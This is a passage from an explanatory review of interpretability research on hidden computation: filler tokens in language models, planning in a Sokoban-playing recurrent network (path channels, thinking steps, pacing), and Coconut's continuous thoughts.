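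In this table, the two atomic numbers are clearest at almost the same layer, so the model probably recalls them in parallel at different positions. The addition clearly comes later, because it needs both numbers.

When the model answers wrongly, both atomic numbers usually remain readable but the correct sum is almost absent. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model recalled the numbers but failed to add them. The readable numbers are the stronger evidence because they make a failure of memory less likely. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, because a model that strongly represented the right sum in its last layers would most likely have written it.

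Brauer and colleagues then checked how well someone could recover the hidden numbers without knowing the question. In DeepSeek V3, the two addends were the highest-ranking numbers in 35% of correctly answered examples. When another language model was given the 50 highest-ranking words and asked what DeepSeek V3 had been thinking about, it named both addends 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 36% when it saw only the numbers from the list, and to 39% when the names were left in but random numbers replaced the true addends. The 82% therefore depends on having both the names and the true addends, and partly reflects the second model's ability to match elements with their numbers.

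### Spreading out a single pass

The systems of equations give the clearest comparison between filler and written reasoning, because they have more steps and no facts to recall. In one example, a variable is 50. A second variable is twice the first minus 21, and the question asks for twice the second minus 29. The calculation goes

$$50 \to 100 \to 79 \to 158 \to 129.$$

Brauer and colleagues compared 500 examples under each of three conditions on DeepSeek V3. With no filler, the values in the calculation appear at the answer position, with the early steps in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the point where the model writes it. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order as without filler but are spread across the dots.

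The computation at the dots therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like written reasoning done silently. This is expected, because the dots add parallel computation but no layers. DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers are evidently enough for four dependent operations on many of these questions, even without filler.

If the model follows the same order of steps with or without the dots, it is not obvious why they nearly double its accuracy. Without filler, a few positions at the end of the question have to find the right definitions, hold several numbers and combine them without mixing them up. Filler plausibly helps by letting the model keep copies at different positions, so one failed attempt does less damage, but the experiments don't test this. The comparison between filler and written reasoning also relies on averaged maps for one task,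 and Brauer and colleagues say it does not prove that the model uses different algorithms for the two.

### Transplanting the dots

A readable value might have no effect on the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also used a form of activation patching. Later positions use attention to read vectors at the dots. The researchers replaced these vectors in one question, the target, with those from another, the donor, and left everything else unchanged.

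For example, the target question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor for the atomic number of oxygen plus 93, which is 101. If the answer depends on a number stored at the dots, the transplant should push the model from 128 towards 101. These are the results for DeepSeek V3:

| Transplant | Rank of the donor's answer, before → after | Full swaps to the donor's answer |
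|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one differs | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| Two facts, second one differs | 90 → 32 | 2.8% |

The rank is the place of the donor's answer among all the tokens the model could write next. It improves sharply in every case, so the dots contain information about the particular question, and the model uses it. A general effect of filler on attention could not favour the donor's answer, because the target question had the same number of dots before the transplant.

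The effect is also concentrated at the positions where the numbers can be read with the logit lens. In the two-fact task, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 of 53 filler positions where the first atomic number was often readable, and this produced 93% of the shift in rank. Transplanting the other 41 positions moved the donor's answer by only 12 places and never produced a swap.

But full swaps are uncommon. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer about 35% of the time, and most of the new answers matched neither question. One likely reason is that the original question is still in the prompt. The answer position can read it directly as well as through the dots, so after the transplant that position receives two conflicting sets of numbers.

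The experiment also omits the most direct test of why filler helps, which is to transplant dots from an unrelated problem and measure how much of the accuracy gain remains. Brauer and colleagues report ranks and changed answers, neither of which measures the remaining gain.

### Filler that cannot contain an answer

Filler sometimes helps even when it comes before the question, where the model can't yet compute anything about the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put strings of slashes between the general instructions and the question. They tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which wrote out their solutions as usual. All six improved on a set of 500 math problems, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

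Their explanation begins with the fact that the attention weights at a position always add up to 1. Added tokens take a small share, which leaves less for everything else. If $a$ is the output of attention at some word without filler, the output with filler is roughly

$$a' = \lambda a + b,$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 and $b$ comes from the filler. For example, if the slashes take a tenth of the attention, then $\lambda$ is 0.9 and $b$ is a tenth of the vector that the slashes contribute. All the slashes have nearly the same vector, so $b$ pushes the activations in one direction without adding information.

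Shi and colleagues find that this shift leaves fewer activations near zero in the first layer's perceptron and more large ones. Digits and mathematical operators have an unusually high share of activations near zero, so the researchers suggest that the shift makes these important tokens stand out more.

To test this, they removed the slashes and pushed some of the near-zero activations outward directly, by random amounts:

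| Model and test | Ordinary | With slashes | With direct shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 500 math problems | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500 math problems | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The direct shift raised accuracy in all four comparisons, although it gave the model no added positions for computation. This is good evidence that changing activations can be enough to produce a gain. The differences are small, though. AIME 2024 is a competition with only 30 problems, so one more correct answer is worth 3.3 points. The shift's settings also need tuning, and accuracy drops when they are outside certain ranges.

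The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. Shi and colleagues first describe $b$ as a push in nearly the same direction everywhere, but then treat it as random noise that averages to zero to show that it spreads the activations out. A constant push would move the activations without necessarily spreading them out.

Their account does offer a reason why too much filler is harmful. They tried adding up to 70 tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply when there were too many. They attribute the drop to a shift so large that it distorts the meaning of the prompt. The idea that filler provides room to compute doesn't by itself predict this decline, since a model could leave the extra positions unused.

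However, this mechanism can't explain most of what Brauer and colleagues observed. In their tests, filler helped only after the question, and the contents of certain dots moved the model towards a particular wrong answer. The two sets of experiments also differ too much for one to refute the other. Shi and colleagues used much smaller models that could reason in writing. When the slashes came at the very end of the prompt, the model only repeated them and got every problem wrong.

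Both mechanisms may also occur in large models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that some gains persist even when the filler cannot attend to the question, so those gains can't come from intermediate results stored at the filler.

### Intermediate results or anticipated futures?

The values that Brauer and colleagues decoded are intermediate results. The model never has to write the atomic number of boron or the 79 in the system of equations, but it needs these numbers to calculate its answer. It holds them at different positions, much as Pfau and colleagues' trained models appear to have done with sums of pairs.

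The final answer can be decoded from the filler because the model finishes the calculation a few positions early. On the equations, the answer was among the five highest-ranking numbers decoded from the filler for 65% of the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. Whether this counts as lookahead is less obvious, because the answer is a word the model writes later. But lookahead also has to affect what the model writes now, and the researchers supplied the dots, so the model had nothing to choose there. Even when Kimi K2.5 wrote its own dots, the answer had no bearing on whether the next symbol should be a dot.

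These results don't rule out that filler can contain a plan. Each question has one correct answer and doesn't require choosing between sequences of actions, so the model didn't need a plan. The logit lens could also miss a plan that doesn't correspond to words in the vocabulary.

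## How does a Sokoban-playing network store and build a plan?

Unlike the arithmetic and trivia questions, Sokoban requires a choice between sequences of actions. Researchers have studied one small Sokoban-playing network in enough detail to describe how particular weights build a route for a box.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

A standard level has 10 × 10 squares with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. Because the player can't pull, a box in a corner can never be moved again, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. If a box is not on a target and can no longer reach one, the level is lost.

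The rewards can make a bad move look attractive. In the training setup that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, each move loses 0.1, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, and finishing the level earns 10. Suppose a narrow corridor has one target at its entrance and another at the far end, next to a second box. Pushing a nearby box onto the entrance target earns 1 but blocks the corridor, so the player can no longer finish the level and earn the 10. The rule "push the nearest box to the nearest target" therefore fails, and a player who looks ahead will first push the nearby box out of the way.

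### Three layers, three times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each of its three recurrent layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board, so the network's state keeps the board's layout. To update a square, a layer applies a small set of weights, called a kernel, to the 3 × 3 patch around it. The layer uses the same kernel everywhere on the board, so a rule learned for one square works on all of them.

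The three layers run in sequence three times per move, and each run is called a tick. The state then carries over to the next move. Kernels pass information only one square per layer, but a shortcut sends each channel's average and maximum over the whole board to every square. After the third tick, an ordinary network turns the state into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

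Guez and colleagues trained the network on reward alone, with no world model or search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large image network without recurrence and 84% for a system with built-in simulation of future moves. A recurrent network whose state was a flat list instead of a grid solved 74%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

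Guez and colleagues treat planning as a property of behaviour. They expect a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and use extra thinking time, and their network did all three. A large collection of learned rules of thumb might do the same, so later researchers looked for plans in the activations.

### Reading future moves from the state

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and gave every square of the board two labels. One is the direction in which the player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Because the labels depend on the network's later moves, the researchers could fill them in only after each level had ended.

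They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 activations at a single square in one layer. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases the probe finds, and has a maximum of 1. In the second layer, the box probe scored 0.91 to 0.93 for all four directions. A probe given only the raw contents of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

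That baseline is weak, because one square of the raw board shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. In a fairer comparison, both probes read a 3 × 3 patch. The raw-board probe scored 0.40 to 0.42, and the probe on the second layer's activations scored 0.93 to 0.94. The network has therefore computed information about future pushes that a simple probe can't get from nearby squares of the board. The larger patch helped the activation probe very little, so the network stores most of this information at the square where the push will happen.

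When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They then followed these routes from tick to tick on levels designed to make the changes easy to see:

- In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor. The box would have blocked the player's way to the side from which it next had to be pushed. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor.
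- In another, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. The route of the other box then changed to a different target.
- When the researchers added a wall across a route after the first move, the arrows went round it. When they removed a wall and so opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in some levels but not in others.
- Routes formed even on boards without a player, although in some cases they later disappeared.

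Bush and colleagues see the first two cases as signs that the network evaluates its plans. They describe the process as a parallel search in two directions because several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. These are selected examples, though, and a changed arrow is only indirect evidence of evaluation. The arrows could also change without the network comparing complete alternatives, if information about a distant obstacle took several ticks to arrive and then cancelled the route.

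### Steering the network

Bush and colleagues edited the network's state to test whether the decoded routes affect its behaviour. A probe has a vector for each label, and adding the vector for "right" to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to output "right" there. They made two sets of 200 levels, each by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the player could take a short or long route, and in the other, a box could be pushed along either a short or long route. At every move, they added the "never" vector along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the player or box had set off along it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route.

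| Layer edited | Player's route | Same edit, random vectors | Box's route | Same edit, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about the same size as the real ones, so disturbing the state doesn't explain most of the effect. But these edits partly mark the present move as well as later ones. A further experiment with sealed corridors, like the one described above, separates present and later moves more clearly. Without extra thinking time, the network solved none of the 200 levels in this experiment. Bush and colleagues then added one vector at the corridor's entrance, for the player stepping into the corridor later. With this edit to the second layer, the network often pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level, so editing a later move changed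 an earlier one, as lookahead requires.

Directly editing the nearby box's push direction in the second layer worked no better than adding random vectors, but it worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes in the second layer or between the second and third layers, then adjusts the box's route.

### A harder test

Handmade levels with a clear alternative route are favourable conditions for an edit. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC on the hard set of standard levels, which a trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts. They also edited the state more precisely. If $h$ is the state at a square and $p$ the probe's vector for a direction, the probe's score for that direction is $h \cdot p$. The smallest change that raises this score to a chosen value $\alpha$ is

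$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

For example, if the score is 5 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit adds enough of $p$ to raise the score by 25. If the score is already above 30, the edit adds none. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
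| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is filled next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits that the network followed. The best-case figure for directions counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the network often did not follow an edit that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. That allowance is sensible, but it makes success easier, so the average effect of 49.3% is the more cautious estimate.

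The box probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and edits made with it often changed what the network did. The other probes show that a probe can predict the network's behavior without giving much control over it. For example, the probe for the next box had an F1 score of 74.2%, but editing its prediction rarely changed which box moved.

Differences in method may explain why the player probe had a weak effect, while Bush and colleagues' edits to the player's route nearly always worked. Bush and colleagues marked out a whole route and repeated the edit move after move. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and left the rest of the old plan in place, which they suggest may have made the network malfunction. The player's route may also matter less while the player is pushing a box, because the box's route then determines the move.

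### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, so it can include some that only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined each of the 2024 network's 96 channels and were able to read the plan without a probe. Many channels each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. If a "right" channel is active at three neighbouring squares in a row, the plan is to push the box right three times.

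They found 20 such channels for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine directions, and call these 59 the path channels. Most of the other 37 mark targets, boxes or the next move, or have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so two plans can use the same square. Suppose one box has to move right across a square soon, and another has to move down across it much later. A short-term channel holds "right" while a long-term channel holds "down". Once the first box has passed, "right" switches off and "down" moves into a short-term channel.

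To test whether the path channels carry the plan from move to move, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the current board and the remaining channels. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. The path channels evidently carry most of the plan from move to move, though the others contribute something.

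Editing the box channels directly made the network take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the best probe. Editing the player channels did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The rate was lower for the player channels than for the box channels because the player channels affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The network must then turn the box plan into a move. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so a player channel copies the box's "down" path, shifted up by one square. Other paths in the player channels lead the player to the box. Another set of channels picks out the move at the player's current square and spreads it across the board, where the final layers read it. Editing these channels changed the move in 99.7% of cases.

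### How the paths grow

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also traces how the weights build these paths. The picture of the board first activates path channels around each box and each target. The activations near a box point away from it, while those near a target mark squares from which a push would bring a box closer to the target.

Kernels between the path channels then extend each path. If "right" is active at a square, meaning that a box there would be pushed right, the forward kernel activates "right" at the next square to the right. The backward kernel activates "right" at the square to the left, where the box would have come from. Other kernels connect different directions and allow turns, but they are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

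Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which weakens a path that leads nowhere. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so the strongest direction switches off the others.

A small example shows how these parts work together. The box is at a1 and the target at d3:

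| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | | | |
| **2** | | wall | wall | |
| **3** | | | wall | target |

There are walls below and to the right of these squares. The player can walk along a margin above and to the left, but the example leaves out any route that would take the box there. In each round, every path grows by one square:

| Round | From the box, going right | Back from the target | From the box, going down |
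|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a1 right | d2 down | a1 down |
| 1 | b1 right | d1 down | a2 down |
| 2 | c1 right, which leads to d1 | – | a3 right, after a turn |
| 3 | – | – | b3 right is negative, because c3 is a wall |

By round 2, the paths from the box and from the target have joined into a complete plan to push right three times and then down twice. Meanwhile, the other path has reached a dead end at b3. Over the next three rounds, the negative value travels back through a3 and a2 to a1 and weakens "down" there.

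Suppose "right" at a1 is now 1.0 and "down" is 0.6, and each loses half the other's value in every round. After one round they are 0.7 and 0.1, and after two, 0.65 and −0.25. Only "right" is still active, so the network pushes the box right. These numbers are invented, and the real weights are less tidy. In the real network, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four time steps on a 20 × 20 level.

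This process combines spreading outwards from the goal with filling in dead ends, the two methods that could explain how the maze-solving networks work. The Sokoban network uses the resulting route to choose its next move, so here the same kind of computation is lookahead. It is also iterative refinement, since each pass improves the route from the previous pass.

### Breaking the parts one at a time

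The weights alone suggest what each part does, and the researchers tested several parts by changing them. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The researchers tested pruning on the 20 × 20 level. A path growing back from the target turned at a wall, ran into another wall and weakened, and a different route then formed. When they forced the negative values near that second wall to be positive, the path was not pruned and the network's plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but 48.9% in the short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative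 values from competing directions, which probably explains part of the difference.

The account also explains why the network fails on large zigzag levels and suggests a fix. With its final layers replaced to handle larger boards, the network solved zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15 squares. The activation fades as a path gets longer, and on a larger board it disappears before the path is complete. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and extend the state by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25. Multiplying them by a larger factor could make it get stuck on a wrong path.

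Four other DRCs, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. The account doesn't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

### Is it search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not use explicit search, because they had not found evidence of it. They had seen the predicted route of a box change over time, but had not found two plans present at once or a mechanism for choosing between them. Two further tests also showed no signs of search.

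The researchers used probes to look for the value of each plan. A probe covering the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the network's estimate of future reward, which it could probably do by counting the squares on the planned route. Probes at individual squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were picking up separate values for different plans.

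The other test compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising partial solution. The number of partial solutions A* had to extend poorly predicted how much thinking time the network needed. This is only weak evidence that the network does not search at all, because a network that extends many paths at once would need time in proportion to the length of the route, not the number of alternatives.

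The mechanism described in 2025 settles part of the dispute. The network builds several partial routes at once, extending them from both ends, and competition between channels selects one. Bush and colleagues were therefore largely right about how the plan forms, although they studied a different DRC with less training. The 2024 study missed both the simultaneous routes and the mechanism for choosing between them.

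It is less clear that the network compares the outcomes of its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the strength of a path resembles a value, because targets strengthen it, obstacles weaken it and the network chooses the strongest path. But they show that this strength doesn't measure how good a route is. They put two unfinished routes in the network's initial state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. Every move reduces the reward, so the shorter route was better, but the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

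The network therefore tends to settle on whichever route connects first, or on the most strongly connected route if several connect at the same time. In normal play this usually favours short routes, since they take fewer passes to build. The only outcome the mechanism clearly evaluates is whether a route is blocked. Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition of search requires. The network generates partial plans and selects among them, but there is no evidence that it estimates the reward from each plan and picks the one with the highest estimate.

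The 2025 paper makes the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. It points out that the learned goal differs slightly from the training reward, since the strength of a path doesn't include the penalty for each move. The experiment with half-built routes is evidence for this difference, but only from an artificial starting state. The mesa-optimizer claim depends on treating path strength as a value, and whether that is justified is the part of the search question that remains open.

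## Do extra steps improve that plan, and does the network seek them?

The DRC extends its routes by only a few squares per move, so it often has to act before a route is complete. If this is why it fails some levels, it should do better with more time before the first move, and the plan in its activations should improve during that time. Researchers have tested both predictions, and have also found that the agent sometimes delays its first push by walking in circles.

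### What six thinking steps change

Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They tested five DRCs on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the success rate rose by about 5%. A recurrent network whose state was a flat list showed no such gain, so a recurrent state alone is not enough to benefit from waiting.

The choice of levels probably made the gain larger. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a smaller DRC had failed in ten attempts. They reset that network's state at every move, so it could not carry an unfinished plan between moves, and the set probably contains many levels where extra steps help. Ordinary levels leave little room for improvement, because the full DRC already solves 99% of them.

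In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised their DRC's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, with a slight fall beyond 16 steps. The net gain hides some losses:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without them | 6.87% |
| Failed, but solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved either way, with a higher total reward | 18.98% |
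| Solved either way, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved either way, with a lower reward | 5.26% |
| Failed either way | 16.50% |

Without thinking steps, the network failed 23.4% of the levels. With six steps, it solved almost three in ten of these. It solved three times as many levels only with the steps as only without them. These two numbers would have been about equal if the steps had only changed at random which levels it solved.

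Individual levels show both effects. In one, the network without extra steps pushes a box into the path of another and can't finish, but with extra steps it moves the boxes in an order that works. In another, which it solves either way, the extra steps make it start with the wrong box and then backtrack.

The levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions on average. But no single number of steps suits every level. Among larger levels from a public collection, the network solved one only when given 128 steps, and solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

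### Why the success rate is not enough

These results fit several explanations. The network's state might settle, its estimate of the next move might improve, or its routes might grow until they reveal that a tempting push would block something. Any of these would produce the gain that Guez and colleagues counted as a sign of planning. The weak link between thinking time and how much work A* search has to do doesn't distinguish between them either.

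The timing of the first push is more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on levels the network solved only with six thinking steps, removing those steps made it push its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps prevented this greedy mistake. Because timing describes only the agent's behavior, they also used the box probe to follow its plan during the thinking steps. The decoded routes became longer and predicted the network's later pushes more accurately.

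Bush and colleagues found the same improvement in their own DRC. Over five thinking steps (15 ticks), the probes' average F1 score on 1,000 levels rose in all three layers. The board does not change during thinking steps, so the improvement must come from the added computation. In normal play, predictions could also improve because fewer moves remain.

However, the F1 score compares the decoded plan with what the network later does, not with a correct solution, so a network that consistently follows bad plans can also score well. For example, the box probe scored 84.5% on Taufeeque and colleagues' image network without recurrence, close to its 86.4% on the DRC, which was tested on a harder set of levels. But the non-recurrent network solved only 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC. A rising F1 score is therefore evidence of a better plan only if the network's results also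 improve.

### Longer corridors need more time

Bush and colleagues connected the plan and the results most directly with a set of handmade levels. Each contains the sealed-corridor trap, in which a player who pushes the nearby box onto the entrance target can no longer reach the box at the far end. The researchers varied the corridor's length and recorded how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels:

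| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The network needs one more thinking step for every four extra squares of corridor. A route that grows at a steady speed would take time in proportion to its length, whereas a state that only needed to settle should take about the same time for any corridor. The decoded plans show such a route growing. In the longest corridors, the plan at first is to push the nearby box onto the target, while the player's planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the box out of the way.

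This doesn't show whether the path causes the change. Bush and colleagues tested that in sealed-corridor levels, where adding part of the plan to the network's state had much the same effect as giving the network more time.

The main evidence that the network uses the extra steps to plan is that the plan grows during those steps and that changing the plan changes the first push. A stricter test would give the network the extra steps but prevent the plan from growing. If the plan's growth accounts for the gain from extra steps, the gain should disappear.

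### When time does not help

Extra steps help only if the network can keep extending its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that no number of thinking steps helped on the large zigzag levels, where activation fades along the route. In 2025, they observed that the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares in another large level. These failures are therefore compatible with the planning account.

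The image network without recurrence has a readable plan, which it builds up over its early and middle layers within a single pass. But it keeps no state between moves, so it computes the same thing each time it sees the same board, and thinking steps can't help it. To benefit from extra steps, a network therefore needs both a plan and a state in which it can keep working on that plan.

A smaller DRC, with one recurrent layer that runs once per move, does have such a state. Its plan improved during thinking steps and it solved more levels, but its F1 score reached only about 60%, against 84% for the larger network. On average, the newly solved levels were not longer than those it could already solve, which suggests that it could refine short plans but not build long ones.

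### When the benefit appears in training

If the network uses extra time to improve its plan, that time should start to help when the network learns to represent plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them.

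The copies with the clearest plan representations gained the most levels. So did those whose plans improved the most between the first and fifteenth tick. This fits the planning account, but it is weaker evidence than the corridor experiment because many abilities improve together early in training. The count also leaves out levels that a copy solved without extra time but failed with it.

In Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, most of the benefit of extra steps emerged within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. The competition between directions was in place by 19 million training steps, according to their 2025 analysis. After about 200 million, the benefit held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network had become better at judging when to take time on medium levels, so forced waiting added less.

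### Walking in circles

The DRC can gain extra computation steps even though it has no halting unit. Sometimes the player walks away from a square and returns to it without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and suggest that it gives the network time to complete its plan before a push that it can't undo.

Pacing for six moves incurs 0.6 points in penalties. Training also discounts rewards by about 3% for each step of delay, so the 10 points for finishing a level are worth about 4.0 at step 30 but only 3.3 at step 36. Training should therefore eliminate pacing unless pacing prevents enough failures to make up for these losses.

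Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, most of which started within the first five steps. They then compared the plan during cycles with the plan at the same time steps in levels where the agent was not pacing:

| Measurement | Pacing | Not pacing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start, hard levels | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Gain in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
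| Gain in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The low starting score is the best evidence that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is less convincing, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. On the hard levels, each step closes about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score in both cases. The distributions also overlap, and many cycles bring no more improvement than ordinary steps.

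Three experiments changed the available time or its price:

- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In the smaller DRC, they removed about 60%.
- Whenever the agent was about to walk a cycle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same course as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution in the training set. Walking usually achieved nothing that standing still did not.
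- They trained new networks that could choose to wait. A move always cost 0.1, while a wait cost between 0.05 and 0.1. As waiting became cheaper, the networks replaced many of their cycles with waits, and the total number of steps spent on either stayed roughly constant.

The third experiment is the best evidence that training rewards the delay itself. If the cycles were only clumsy walking, reducing the penalty for waiting would have been less likely to make waits replace them. Delay also reduced the value of later rewards, so the smaller penalty removed only part of the disadvantage of waiting. This weakens the simpler explanation that networks take more time when the penalty for it is smaller. The success rate fell from 70% to 60% across these networks. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the rates as similar, but a ten-point drop is large enough that the networks may have differed in more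 than how they spent their time.

### Deliberate delay or a changing plan?

Some cycles are probably unrelated to gaining time. About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small share are accidental.

A cycle can also result from a change of plan. In one handmade level with two equally good paths, the agent takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and then goes left. This counts as a cycle, but the agent might have set off before the network had settled on a path. Cycles like this would also start with a poor plan, and they would tend to disappear if the network could settle on a path before the agent moved. Most of the evidence for pacing therefore also fits a change of plan. The networks that learned to wait are harder to explain this way, because they stood still instead of setting off in one direction and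 turning back.

Even if the delay is useful, the network may not represent that it is delaying. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. No one has found anything like the halting probability of adaptive computation time in the DRC.

The DRC may not need such a signal. The player's moves normally follow from a box's route, so if no route is strong enough yet, nothing directs the player to push, and it may wander until one forms. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out after it has made a level unsolvable, even though extra time can no longer help. This is consistent with a network that wanders whenever it lacks a workable route. Training could have preserved this behaviour because wandering early in a level gives the route time to form.

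## Can hidden steps be trained to look ahead, and is lookahead possible without them?

The Sokoban network learned from reward alone to use extra time to plan. Researchers have tried to get something similar from language models by training hidden steps to represent several options at once or to predict later words. Other studies have found lookahead in networks without extra steps.

### Coconut

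Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Instead of turning its last hidden state into a word and reading that word as its next input, a Coconut model feeds the hidden state itself back in. After a question of $i$ tokens, the inputs are

$$e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \ldots$$

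where $e(x)$ is the vector for a token and $h$ is the last hidden state at a position. Each state that the model reads back in is a continuous thought. Unlike a pause token, it carries a result into another full pass. Six thoughts in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, add 72 layer applications in series.

Training begins with written solutions. Each stage then replaces another written step with one or two continuous thoughts, until the answer is the only text left. Only errors in the remaining words count toward the training objective, so a thought has to help predict the words that follow but doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced.

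Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of questions about invented categories. Each question lists facts such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The facts form a network with many dead ends. In one example, Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. To see what the thoughts contained, the researchers made the model switch back to words and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. After one thought, "lempus" was the most likely, at 0.33. After two, "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", had a probability of 0.87, and the model solved the problem. With only one thought, it finished at an irrelevant category. A model that wrote out its reasoning reached a dead end and then invented a fact to continue.

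Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time instead of following one route to its end. The example shows that the model had not committed to "lempus". But any language model assigns probabilities to many words before it picks one, and 0.33 could mean that the model was unsure which category to name, not that it was following four routes.

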